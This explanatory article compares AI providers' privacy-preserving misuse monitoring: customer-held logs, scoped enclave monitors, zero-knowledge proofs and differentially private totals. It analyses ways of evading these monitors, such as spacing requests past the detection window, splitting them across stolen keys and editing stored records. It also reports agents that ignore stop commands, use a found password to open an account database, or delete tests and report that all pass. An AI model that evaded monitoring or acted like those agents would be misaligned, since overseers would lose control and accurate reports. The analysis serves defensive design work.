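In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that requiring data logs would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI did not adopt the rule, and days later it previewed a way to look for such attacks without seeing the conversations.

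Anthropic loosened its retention requirement less than three months after launch, but thirty days is still the default for Mythos-class models. Eligible businesses can temporarily have zero retention, until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock, and AWS now keeps and reviews Bedrock's records itself. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change by describing it as a reversal. Anthropic's longer-term replacement, which lets customers store the records, entered public beta in November, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

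## Letting customers hold the monitoring records

A customer can store its own prompts and answers and let the provider's software search them for signs of misuse. The provider can then connect requests made days apart without keeping the text. OpenAI previewed a system of this kind, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced another, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, as an alternative to its 30-day retention rule. Both are for businesses, and Axios reports that OpenAI's does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

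Both companies want to catch attacks whose individual requests look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials across sessions.

### From a request to an alert

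Suppose the customer who wants a port scanner uses Claude under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The prompt reaches the servers as readable text, the model answers it, and the usual classifiers screen the exchange. The system then writes the prompt and answer to the customer's cloud storage and encrypts them with the customer's key. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.

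Anthropic's monitoring software then reads a rolling window of this stored traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Tuesday's question about mail servers and Thursday's question about surviving a restart can fall in the same window, so the monitor may connect them. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report from its storage or through an API, opens the transcripts it already holds, and decides what happened.

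The customer's key gives the customer control over access to the text, although the monitor can still read it. The customer can log each time the provider's software reads a record, and it can withdraw the key. Without the key, the provider could not monitor the account across requests and would presumably suspend it.

OpenAI's system works in much the same way. A customer with zero data retention must first set up its own storage. According to OpenAI's newsletter, the company's software analyses the content, discards it, and keeps only narrowly defined signals about any abuse. The main difference is who receives the alert.

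| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in a second version | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What the monitor reads | Prompts and responses from related interactions | Prompts and responses in a rolling window |
| Who runs the monitor | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on services they manage |
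| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case |
| What the provider receives | The alert's category and severity | Whatever the customer's team reports back |
| Who reviews the conversation | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
| Status in early December 2026 | A documented option for approved customers | Public beta for eligible customers since 23 November |

According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to the customer, with no mention of a copy for Anthropic. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and then reports back to Anthropic. If that is the only channel, Anthropic learns about a pattern spread over several weeks only if the customer chooses to describe it.

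Anthropic probably learns more about single requests. Under its zero-retention agreements in general, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. It may also store content when needed to comply with the law or to "combat misuse or harm", which is a broad exception. The terms for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may be narrower. CX Today advises buyers to ask exactly what "zero retention" covers, including metadata and safety signals, which seems sensible for both companies' systems.

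When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service, Anthropic is even further removed from the alerts, because the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Amazon and Google as the data processors for these services, meaning they handle the data on the customer's behalf, and refers customers to those companies' terms. Support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come.

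In August, before Anthropic's announcement, the two companies' positions seemed further apart. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. About a week later, Anthropic went further than OpenAI by letting the customer hold both the case and the alert.

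Some customers may choose only part of the arrangement. In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a company could apparently store its own records and still let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations. That might be the better choice for a small firm with no security team. According to Pogorelec, however, no one at Anthropic or the cloud company can review the content in the November beta.

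### When OpenAI keeps the content anyway

OpenAI's documentation for developers lists three situations in which the company stores content from a customer who normally has zero retention.

The narrowest exception concerns images. OpenAI scans the images and files that customers upload, and if its classifier detects possible child sexual abuse, the company keeps the image for its staff to review. It does this under every privacy setting, including zero retention, because of its reporting duty under US law. The documentation describes the exception only for images, so a written prompt would not trigger it.

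Under Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI tells a customer in writing that they can no longer use a certain model with zero retention, then stores their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. OpenAI's automated systems can analyse the logs, but its staff can't read them unless the law requires it. The only condition in the documentation is that OpenAI give advance notice, so it has wide discretion over which models and customers this affects.

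These logs may also be incomplete. OpenAI says that, for at least some requests, it may keep flagged content and a sample of the rest. Suppose the sample were a random 10%, and the live classifiers flagged neither the question about mail servers nor the one about surviving a restart. The logs would then contain both questions only 1% of the time. Sampling would work much better against an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of one prompt, because dozens of them would end up in the logs.

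Safety Retention is the exception that lets OpenAI's staff read text for safety reasons. OpenAI can impose it on a specific customer if that is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity", but again has to notify the customer in writing first. OpenAI may then store and read content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. The customer's other content stays under the ordinary terms.

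OpenAI can therefore change its zero-retention promise to a customer, one model at a time, by sending a letter. The promise is still better than none, because the customer learns of the change in time to stop sending sensitive documents.

### A stolen key

Suppose a thief copies an API key from a bank developer's laptop and uses it to plan an attack on the bank. The live classifiers don't flag the thief's questions, because they look like reasonable questions from a paying customer. A monitor that analyzes several weeks of traffic might detect that a key the developer had used during office hours to write tests is now being used at three in the morning to ask about mail servers.

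The bank wants to know if a developer's key has been stolen, so sending it the alert works well. Its security team can phone the developer, confirm the theft and cancel the key within minutes. A reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI could read the same conversation and still not know whether it came from a thief or from the developer working late. Customer review has its clearest advantage in credential theft, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* treats as the case that makes the design worth understanding.

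But customers then have to staff the alert queue themselves, as Help Net Security points out. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Banks like these presumably have people watching for alerts all night, while a small law firm might not see a weekend Safety Case until Monday morning.

If the thief has also broken into the bank's cloud account, they might be able to delete the stored conversations or the Safety Cases before anyone sees them. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the records under separate credentials, but under the 30-day rule the thief would also have had to break into Anthropic or its cloud partner to delete them.

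A thief could also try to avoid detection by spacing out requests. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not disclose how long its rolling window is, which makes it hard to judge how much this would hide. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, discussed below, reported in September that customers would have to keep their records for 30 days. If so, the records of two questions asked five weeks apart would never be in storage at the same time.

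Storing each customer's records separately could also help a thief who has keys from several companies. In the earlier example of a monitor that flags 20% of an attacker's requests, a provider that investigated any account with at least four flags in 30 requests caught 88% of attackers. If the attacker splits those requests evenly among three companies' keys, each company sees only ten. Each company then has about a 12% chance of seeing four or more flags, and the chance that at least one of the three investigates is about 32%. Anthropic says detection requires comparing data across accounts, but does not explain in its announcement whether the monitor can compare different customers' accounts.

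### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Both companies also want to detect agents that misbehave without any human attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop. Pogorelec mentions agents that exploit software flaws to get into internal databases or other organisations' systems.

Suppose an agent repairing a bank's payment software finds a password and uses it to open a database of customers' accounts. The bank needs to know so it can check what the agent read or changed. The model's developer needs to know too, because the same model works for thousands of other companies and may do the same thing there.

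Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank receives the Safety Case and can read the whole transcript, while Anthropic depends on the bank's report. The bank may prefer to say little, especially if the agent broke into someone else's system and the bank could be sued. If the same fault appeared at 200 customers and one in ten reported it, Anthropic would have 20 accounts, each in a different security team's words.

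OpenAI would receive an alert from all 200 if its monitor caught every case and had a suitable category for them. It could then see that the fault was common and becoming more so after a new release, but it would need customers to share their transcripts to find out what the cases had in common, such as a particular tool or a badly worded instruction. In its preview, OpenAI invites customers to share information to clarify legitimate activity or support an investigation, but doesn't require them to.

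A developer needs automatic alerts to show how often a failure happens and a few complete transcripts to help engineers find the cause, but neither system guarantees the transcripts. Anthropic also promises not to use the stored content to train its models or classifiers, so a failure that its monitor detects at a bank doesn't directly improve the next monitor. Anthropic's engineers would first have to reproduce the failure in their own laboratory.

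Larger incidents would be harder to investigate. METR needed detailed evidence of the agents' actions to work out how hundreds of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had been working for 50 customers who each held their own records, METR might have needed permission from all 50.

The records OpenAI holds also depend on which product the customer uses. OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention on its agents endpoint (an endpoint is an address to which customers' software sends requests), and keeps monitoring logs there for up to 30 days by default. A customer who builds an agent on the more general Responses endpoint can have zero retention, so OpenAI could hold very different evidence about two agents that behave in the same way.

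### A customer that is the abuser

Suppose the company asking for the port scanner is a front for a group of intruders. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the Safety Case goes to the intruders. They have no reason to report it to Anthropic, and they can learn from it which of their activities the monitor detected. Homomorphic encryption had the same problem when only the user could decrypt the verdict.

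The intruders also control the records. They could delete Tuesday's question, or edit it to look harmless, before the monitor compares it with Thursday's. The provider could guard against this by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which would show any change without revealing the text. It could then suspend customers whose records were missing or altered.

Anthropic still has other defences. It can deny eligibility to a suspicious company, its live classifiers can block individual requests, and a tally of the classifiers' results could expose a careless attacker. But the monitor is meant to find attacks that those classifiers miss. If the monitor's signals reach Anthropic only through the customer, a customer that is the attacker can ignore the alerts.

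OpenAI's design is better in this case because the company receives the category and severity whether or not the customer cooperates, and can use them to decide whether to suspend the account. However, it can't easily tell an intruder from a firm that tests other companies' security with their permission, since both might produce the same severe alert about cyberattacks. An honest firm can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations, but so can an intruder, who can choose or edit them to look innocent.

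OpenAI could then impose Safety Retention and have its staff read whatever the classifiers flag from that point on. But the advance notice would warn the intruders, who would probably stop or move to another service. That would protect OpenAI's other customers but make it harder to find out who the intruders are and whom they have already attacked.

Many abusers will fall somewhere between a thief and a front company. For example, a business may resell the model to thousands of users, one of whom may be planning a break-in. Much like the bank, the business can investigate that user, but it loses money when it bans users. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

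### Text, activations and reasoning

Neither company describes its stored records as including activations. OpenAI's preview refers to prompts and responses, and Anthropic's customers store inputs and outputs.

Cost is one likely reason. At two bytes per number, Llama-3.1-8B's activations take up 262 kilobytes per token, while the token's text takes up about four bytes. The activations from a 10,000-token agent session would fill 2.6 gigabytes, compared with about 40 kilobytes for the transcript. Anthropic does not charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and for every transfer.

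Probes can still run while the model processes a request, because neither system hides anything from the provider at that stage. OpenAI's activation classifiers for cyber abuse could score each request as before. A provider could also store the scores next to the text. This would add only a few bytes and give the later monitor some evidence from the activations. Neither company's announcement mentions this.

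The provider could also recover the activations later by running a stored conversation through the model again, which takes about as much computation as processing the conversation as a prompt. This works only if the provider still has the same version of the model and the record contains every token the model processed, including its written reasoning. If the record contains a summary in place of the reasoning, the recomputed activations will differ from the original ones.

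A reviewer at the bank can't examine the model's activations without its weights. The reviewer sees the prompts, the answers, any tool results, and whatever reasoning the provider returns to customers. This is often enough to detect deception. For example, if an agent reports that all tests pass, the transcript may show that it deleted three of them. But if the only evidence is in the activations, or in reasoning the provider withholds, the reviewer can't see it, and the provider's staff, who might have the tools to interpret it, can't open the conversation.

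OpenAI stores one product of the activations, key/value tensors, for speed rather than monitoring. Even with zero retention, its servers may hold these tensors in encrypted form on their GPUs for up to 24 hours. KV-Cloak was meant to disguise the same kind of cache.

### The case for these systems and the problem of checking them

At USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argued that privacy technology can improve safety. He believes encryption, sealed hardware and attestation offer stronger guarantees than a written policy because people can audit them.

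Whether Private Safety Processing improves both safety and privacy depends on what it replaces. A customer switching from ordinary zero retention gets better monitoring, because OpenAI could previously check each request only by itself. The customer also loses a little privacy, because there is now a record of what employees typed, which managers can read and a court can order the customer to hand over. A customer whose provider previously kept everything for 30 days and let its reviewers read flagged conversations gains a great deal of privacy, but the provider can no longer check its own alerts. Tetali acknowledges that appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult, and the cases of the misbehaving agent and the abusive customer support this.

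Critics object that outsiders have to take the promises on trust. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a company's systems may be able to read data that its employees cannot see. At that time, neither company had published its design, an independent audit, or its monitor's criteria for what is unsafe. The commentary also asks whether someone suing an AI company could obtain logs held by its customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* also notes that the technical details were not public. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible but difficult to verify.

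OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now cites one that has an appendix on Private Retention. A white paper can address the complaint that nobody has explained the design, but readers can't use it to verify that OpenAI's servers follow that design.

A customer such as the bank can use its storage logs to check which records the provider's software read and when. The logs can't show whether the software discarded the text afterwards, or whether it searched for cyberattacks or for employees' political opinions, since both searches would read the same files. Attestation could help here. Tetali's talk mentions it, but OpenAI's preview doesn't.

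Outside assessors could examine parts of the system that customers can't. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. If that work extends to Private Safety Processing, the assessors could test whether the software discards what it reads and whether anything besides the category and severity reaches OpenAI's staff. Their findings would apply only to the version they examined, and OpenAI could change the monitor soon afterwards.

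## Limiting what a monitor can learn and proving the limit

A bank's storage logs can't show what the provider's software was looking for in the bank's records. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a protocol in which the provider and the customer agree beforehand on the questions a monitor may ask, and an enclave runs only those questions.

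### A plan with two signatures

Suppose a bank will let its provider look only for preparations for computer break-ins. The two companies write this limit into a plan, a series of steps that are each either a short program or an instruction to a named open-weight model. Both sign the plan, and attestation lets each confirm that the enclave runs only what they signed.

In Rinberg's *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, the enclave makes a pair of keys, publishes the encryption key and keeps the decryption key. The provider encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores only the ciphertext. It still has Tuesday's question about mail servers and Thursday's about surviving a restart, but it can no longer read either.

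To search the records, the provider sends the enclave a question, such as whether an account's past month looks like preparation for a break-in. The enclave first checks the question against the plan. If the question is in scope, the enclave gives it to the model with the decrypted records and releases the answer in the agreed form. The enclave should reject an out-of-scope question, such as which employees criticise the government, before giving the model any records.

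Ordinary code can restrict each answer to yes or no, however badly the model inside behaves. The plan also has to limit the number of questions, just as an encrypted scheme has to limit the number of verdicts that are decrypted.

Rinberg, who helped design the protocol, has released a prototype that runs on real sealed hardware. In its example, a user uploads her own chats and an AI company may ask only what share of them concern work. The company receives only the totals, and only if they meet a minimum group size of three. The prototype isn't ready for real data, since anyone can sign in as either party, and nobody with a reason to break it has tried. Rinberg reports no error rates or running costs, so the case for the protocol depends on its design.

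That design is vulnerable at the scope check, which in Rinberg's example is itself a language model, Gemma 4 31B. A provider could word a question about political opinions as one about extremist violence. Because the model is open, the provider could also practise on its own copy until it found a wording that passed. Customers could likewise practise until they found a sentence that makes the model call a harmful conversation harmless. Rinberg suggests having the enclave choose at random between several models, so that an attacker has to fool all of them. Each side could also add a secret filter with read-only access and a very small output.

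A commenter on Rinberg's post would prefer closed models because they are harder to practise against, but notes that a closed model could smuggle out information by raising a false alarm as a signal. To address this, the commenter proposes a majority vote among five models, each from a different auditor.

A larger gap is that the provider reads every conversation to answer it and also encrypts it, so the customer has to trust that no second copy exists and that no second monitor runs outside the enclave. Rinberg uses the term "negative commitment" for proof that nothing else is going on, and admits that the enclave doesn't provide it. The proposed substitute is periodic checks for other monitors by an auditor with access to the company's systems. Running the model itself in an enclave would be a stronger solution.

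### Appeals inside the enclave

The protocol lets a wrongly flagged customer contest the flag without handing over the conversation. The customer can correct an error in the data and have the enclave run the question again, or propose a second question that would explain the flag. For example, if the monitor mistook an internal product name for a public figure's name, a second question could establish that. A public log records both failed and successful appeals, so it would show if somebody tried forty edits to find one that defeats the monitor.

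Rinberg argues that a false alarm always implies exonerating evidence somewhere, and that easy appeals therefore allow a more sensitive monitor. This seems too optimistic, because the evidence may be a phone call in which a client gave permission for a port scan, which the enclave cannot check. A more sensitive monitor also forces more honest people to appeal, when most flags are already wrong.

### When the customer refuses a change

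A new jailbreak need not cause a dispute. If the plan covers computer break-ins, the provider can write a question about a new way of breaking in, and the enclave will accept it under the old signatures. But a dispute can arise when the danger lies outside the plan. Suppose the provider learns that people are using its model to design toxins. The bank's plan mentions only break-ins, and the bank's lawyers either want three weeks to consider an amendment or refuse it.

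Rinberg doesn't say what happens when a customer refuses a new question, but the design implies that the old plan stays in force and the provider can't search the stored records for toxins, because it doesn't hold the key. The provider can still suspend the account and, if the contract leaves them outside the plan, retrain the classifiers that screen incoming requests. Suspension prevents further harm from that account but doesn't reveal whether last month's records involve toxins. Refusing therefore helps an abusive customer, and the provider can't tell that customer from an honest one who refuses because the new question is too broad.

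The parties could agree on an emergency clause when they sign the plan. It might let the provider add a question about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons for two weeks. The question would have a yes-or-no answer, and an outside auditor would sign for it instead of the customer. The clause has to name the emergencies in advance. A short list may leave out the next emergency, but with a long one the customer's signature no longer protects much.

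Requiring two signatures also protects each party only from the other, not from a government that could order both to sign. One reader of Gloria Z's review of enclaves begged developers not to build such systems, arguing that little separates private monitoring from ordinary monitoring and that someone will exploit the private kind to get the ordinary kind. The signed plan would at least leave a record that the scope had changed, although the same government could order the parties to keep that record secret.

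### Proving a verdict without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the data used. Its guarantee depends on mathematics, whereas the enclave's depends on hardware and on software with a history of bugs.

The earlier probe with weights (3, 4) gives the activation (2, −1) a score of 2. The party that holds the activation, called the prover, first commits to each number in it by publishing a value that hides the number but prevents the prover from changing it later. In a toy version, the commitment to x is the remainder when 2ˣ × 3ʳ is divided by 23, where r is a secret random number. Exponents wrap around at 11, so −1 counts as 10. If the prover picks r = 5 for the first number and r = 3 for the second, the commitments are 6 and 2.

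The prover then announces the score, 2, and combines the two random numbers the way the probe combines the activation: 3 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 27, which wraps around to 5. The prover announces this 5 too. The verifier, who knows the probe but not the activation, compares the remainders of 6³ × 2⁴, computed from the commitments, and 2² × 3⁵, computed from the announced numbers. Both are 6, so the score is right. The verifier has learned only the score, because the commitment 6 would fit any other number with a different r. A dishonest prover could find a false match among numbers this small, but not in practice among numbers hundreds of digits long.

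A whole language model needs billions of such steps, along with curved functions that don't fit this pattern. The prover therefore works with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and looks up the values of the curved functions in tables.

If the customer keeps the conversations and proves the agreed monitor's verdict to the provider, the provider learns only the verdict. The provider could instead prove to the customer that the agreed monitor produced a verdict, but the customer still wouldn't know what other programs read the same text.

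That second arrangement would fix a weakness of customer-held records, which is that a front company for intruders can ignore an alert that only it receives. The company could not produce a valid proof that the monitor had cleared its conversations, and the provider could suspend any customer that sent no proof. The provider would need a fingerprint of every conversation, taken when it happened, because otherwise the company could submit a valid proof about harmless conversations it had invented. The customer would also need a copy of the monitor, which it could use to practise evading detection. This works only for monitors that read text. A probe reads the model's activations, which the customer can't compute if the model is secret, so the provider would have to produce the proof.

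### How long a proof takes

Proofs have become much faster within a year. *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds for a system called zkLLM to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered such proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*). On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is meant to let users confirm that an answer came from the model they asked for and not from a cheaper substitute or an attacker. Pogorelec puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times (*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

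*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for open-weight models that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running them, and also gives figures for FlashProve. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measures small models on ordinary processors. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a newer measurement of zkLLM, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware differs.

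| Source | Model | Parameters | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | 16 tokens | 104 s |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 0.77 billion | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B, with zkLLM | 7 billion | One pass | 388 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Largest model tested | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 s, plus committing to the weights |
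| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 s |
| Solberg, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, 16 billion used per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 |

A private monitor's proof would have to hide the conversation from whoever checks it, and the fastest systems don't yet do this. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. They reveal some values from the calculation, and anyone who checks a batch can see its prompts. Solberg intends them for auditors of open-weight models, who can handle a 135 MiB proof that takes 19 seconds to check. FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at about 19 MB, and hide the model's weights, but they are checked by users who already know their own conversations.

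By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token after a window of text. This limits its use for checking a chatbot's reply, but it would be enough for a monitor that answers "safe" or "harmful" in one word. The 1,024-token window is a more serious limitation, because the agent sessions that most need monitoring are far longer.

Some schemes reduce the work of proving by checking only part of the calculation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, commits to everything a model computed and proves randomly chosen pieces. The system is designed to catch providers who save money by substituting a smaller model, so by default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. Turning a monitor's "harmful" into "safe" requires changing only one word, and Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system doesn't protect against. Proving one response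 from a model with 0.6 billion parameters still takes 450 seconds. The lightweight scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds, but it reveals the activations along a path through the model, which a private monitor is supposed to hide.

Sampling whole verdicts looks more practical. The customer could commit to every verdict, and the provider could then pick 1% at random and ask for full proofs. If a proof takes 50 times as much compute as running the monitor, this adds only half the monitor's compute. A customer who falsified 500 verdicts would go undetected with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. One who falsified a single verdict would go undetected 99% of the time, so the method is better at catching a customer who falsifies many verdicts than an intruder who falsifies only a few.

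### What a proof leaves open

Even a correct proof that a monitor ran as agreed does not guarantee that its verdict is right. JBShield detected attacks poorly in Min and colleagues' tests, and a proof that it ran exactly as agreed would not have stopped any of the attacks it missed.

An auditor can get some evidence of quality from the method in *zkLLMPoT*, which lets a developer prove that a committed model meets a stated objective on data the auditor chooses. The auditor could pick a thousand harmful requests and have the provider prove that its secret monitor catches at least 900 of them, without seeing the monitor's weights. This would be better than taking the provider's word, but it would only measure performance on the attacks the auditor thought of. Wang (2026), whose *NanoZK* method proves a model's computation one layer at a time, notes that such proofs don't deal with adversarial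 examples, which are inputs built to fool the model.

The whole-number version of a model also behaves a little differently from the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B matches the original's first choice of next token at 86.3% of positions. That is a serious problem for a company that wants to prove what its chatbot said, but a smaller one for monitoring, because the parties can agree to use the whole-number version as the monitor and set the threshold to suit it.

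A proof also covers only the data the prover committed to. It can't show that the records are complete, or that an agent didn't cause damage through an unmonitored account.

### Counting conversations instead of reading them

A provider needs totals to answer questions about misuse that don't concern any particular account, such as whether requests for malware are rising or whether its latest model misleads people more than the last one did.

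Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose in 2024. A model summarised each conversation, and software grouped similar summaries. The system dropped groups with too few users, and a model then described each remaining group without private details. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. To remove the network, Anthropic had to trace the group back to its accounts, which would have been impossible if the system had released only totals. Clio protected privacy through instructions to models, minimum group sizes and testing. It set no mathematical limit on what a description could reveal.

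The grouping step, called clustering, starts by turning each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries about similar subjects have similar lists. The software picks some starting centres and assigns each list to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the assigning and moving until the groups stop changing. Small groups are a privacy risk because the average of a group containing only one person's conversations reflects that person alone.

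A minimum group size helps, but people can get around it. Suppose a system publishes only groups with at least 50 accounts. Somebody who controls 49 accounts could have all of them ask about a rare disease at a particular hospital. If the group appears in the next report, they learn that at least one other person asked about it.

Random noise prevents this. Suppose each user counts once in a group, and the system adds noise z to the count with a probability proportional to e^(−|z|). The noise is within 3 of zero 95% of the time. A group of 500 users might appear as 498 or 502. That error hardly matters to an analyst, but the attacker can't tell whether a group has 49 users or 50. If the system publishes only groups whose noisy count is above 15, a group with one member is published about 4 times in 10 million, while a group of 20 is published 99.7% of the time.

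Google has built these steps into systems with formal privacy guarantees. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) applies differential privacy to the clustering and to the choice of keywords for each cluster. A language model then writes a summary. If the model works only from the protected keywords, the summary can't weaken the guarantee, because nothing computed from the keywords can reveal more about a user than the keywords themselves do.

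*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a second Google system, for AI features that run on people's devices. A "data expert" model reads the data inside an enclave, and differential privacy protects the totals that come out (Tandon, 2026, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*). The enclaves are based on technologies such as AMD's (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*) and let outsiders verify the process. According to Tandon, the system handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, using the small model Gemma 3 4B on ordinary processors. Models with more than 20 billion parameters are still a challenge.

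In May 2026, Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* extended this kind of analysis. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Google Research — Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), one use is to measure how well safety classifiers on Android phones catch real threats when the content never leaves the phone. Overseers of a hidden monitor need this kind of information.

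### Why private totals can't catch one offender

Differential privacy puts a number on how much a system's output can depend on one person. Let D be everybody's data, and D′ the same data with one user's conversations replaced. A system M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy at the level of one user if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

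The number ε limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for rare failures, such as the one-member group that gets through. Tandon gives ε = 1 for the step in Google's system that discovers labels, so e^ε is about 2.72 for that step.

Now suppose someone tries to use such a system to catch an intruder. Let D contain the intruder's real conversations and D′ harmless ones in their place, and let S be every output that flags the intruder's account. The chance of a flag under D′ is the monitor's false positive rate. The definition then says that

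chance of catching the intruder ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate is at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, plus δ. If 100 of 10 million users are intruders, the system will wrongly flag about 10,000 people and, ignoring δ, catch at most 0.27 intruders on average.

Accepting more false alarms doesn't make the method work. The same rule applies to users who are not flagged, so the share of harmless users not flagged can be at most 2.72 times the share of harmful users missed, plus δ. A monitor that caught 93% of harmful users would miss 7%, so it could leave at most 19% of harmless users unflagged and would have to flag at least 81% of them.

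A weaker guarantee allows more detection. The table keeps the false positive rate at 0.1% and ignores δ.

| ε | Highest possible share of harmful users caught |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 7 | 99.9% |

By ε = 7 the limit and the privacy it provides are almost gone, because an output that reliably identifies an intruder could identify a patient or a dissident equally well. Better engineering can't remove this conflict between detection and privacy. The values of ε also add up when the same person appears in several reports, so five reports at ε = 1 offer only as much protection as one at ε = 5.

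The limit on detection also depends on the unit of protection. If a system protects each conversation at ε = 1, rather than each user, the limit for an intruder with seven harmful conversations could be the one for ε = 7. A provider's claim of differential privacy therefore tells readers little about either privacy or detection unless the provider names the unit.

The limit applies to what leaves the system. If the totals show a new kind of jailbreak spreading, the provider can train a classifier to recognise it without anyone having to learn who used it. The provider can then run the classifier on every request, perhaps in an enclave that blocks the answer without reporting the user.

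Totals are better at revealing deception by the model than misuse by customers, because all the customers use the same model. If deception alerts rise from 400 to 900 per 100,000 sessions after an update, noise of two or three won't hide the change, and the provider knows which model to investigate without knowing which customers it misled. A misuse campaign by hundreds of accounts would also show up in the total. But one intruder who asks for a port scanner adds only one to the total, a difference the noise is designed to hide.

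## Checks made outside the hidden computation

Private totals can't expose a single intruder, and a provider that runs a model on encrypted data without a monitor can't read the text or the activations. It can still place checks at the account, wherever the model's output affects another system, and on the user's device, where the prompt is readable until the app encrypts it. *FuseFSS* suggests access controls, rate limits and output checks because the provider can't inspect the encrypted data. None of these checks examines the model's internal representations, so detecting deception requires comparing what the model wrote with evidence from another source.

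### Scanning on the user's device

Client-side scanning searches for banned material on the user's device. In August 2021, Apple announced that its devices would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against a list of known images of child sexual abuse.

The check relied on perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that usually stay the same when an image is resized or re-encoded. In a toy version, a picture has four brightness values, and the hash has a 1 for each value above the picture's average and a 0 for each of the others. The picture (10, 200, 190, 20) has an average of 105, so its hash is 0110. Adding 10 to every value leaves the hash unchanged, but an unrelated picture, (90, 120, 130, 80), has the same hash. Researchers soon published attacks on Apple's hash function, NeuralHash.

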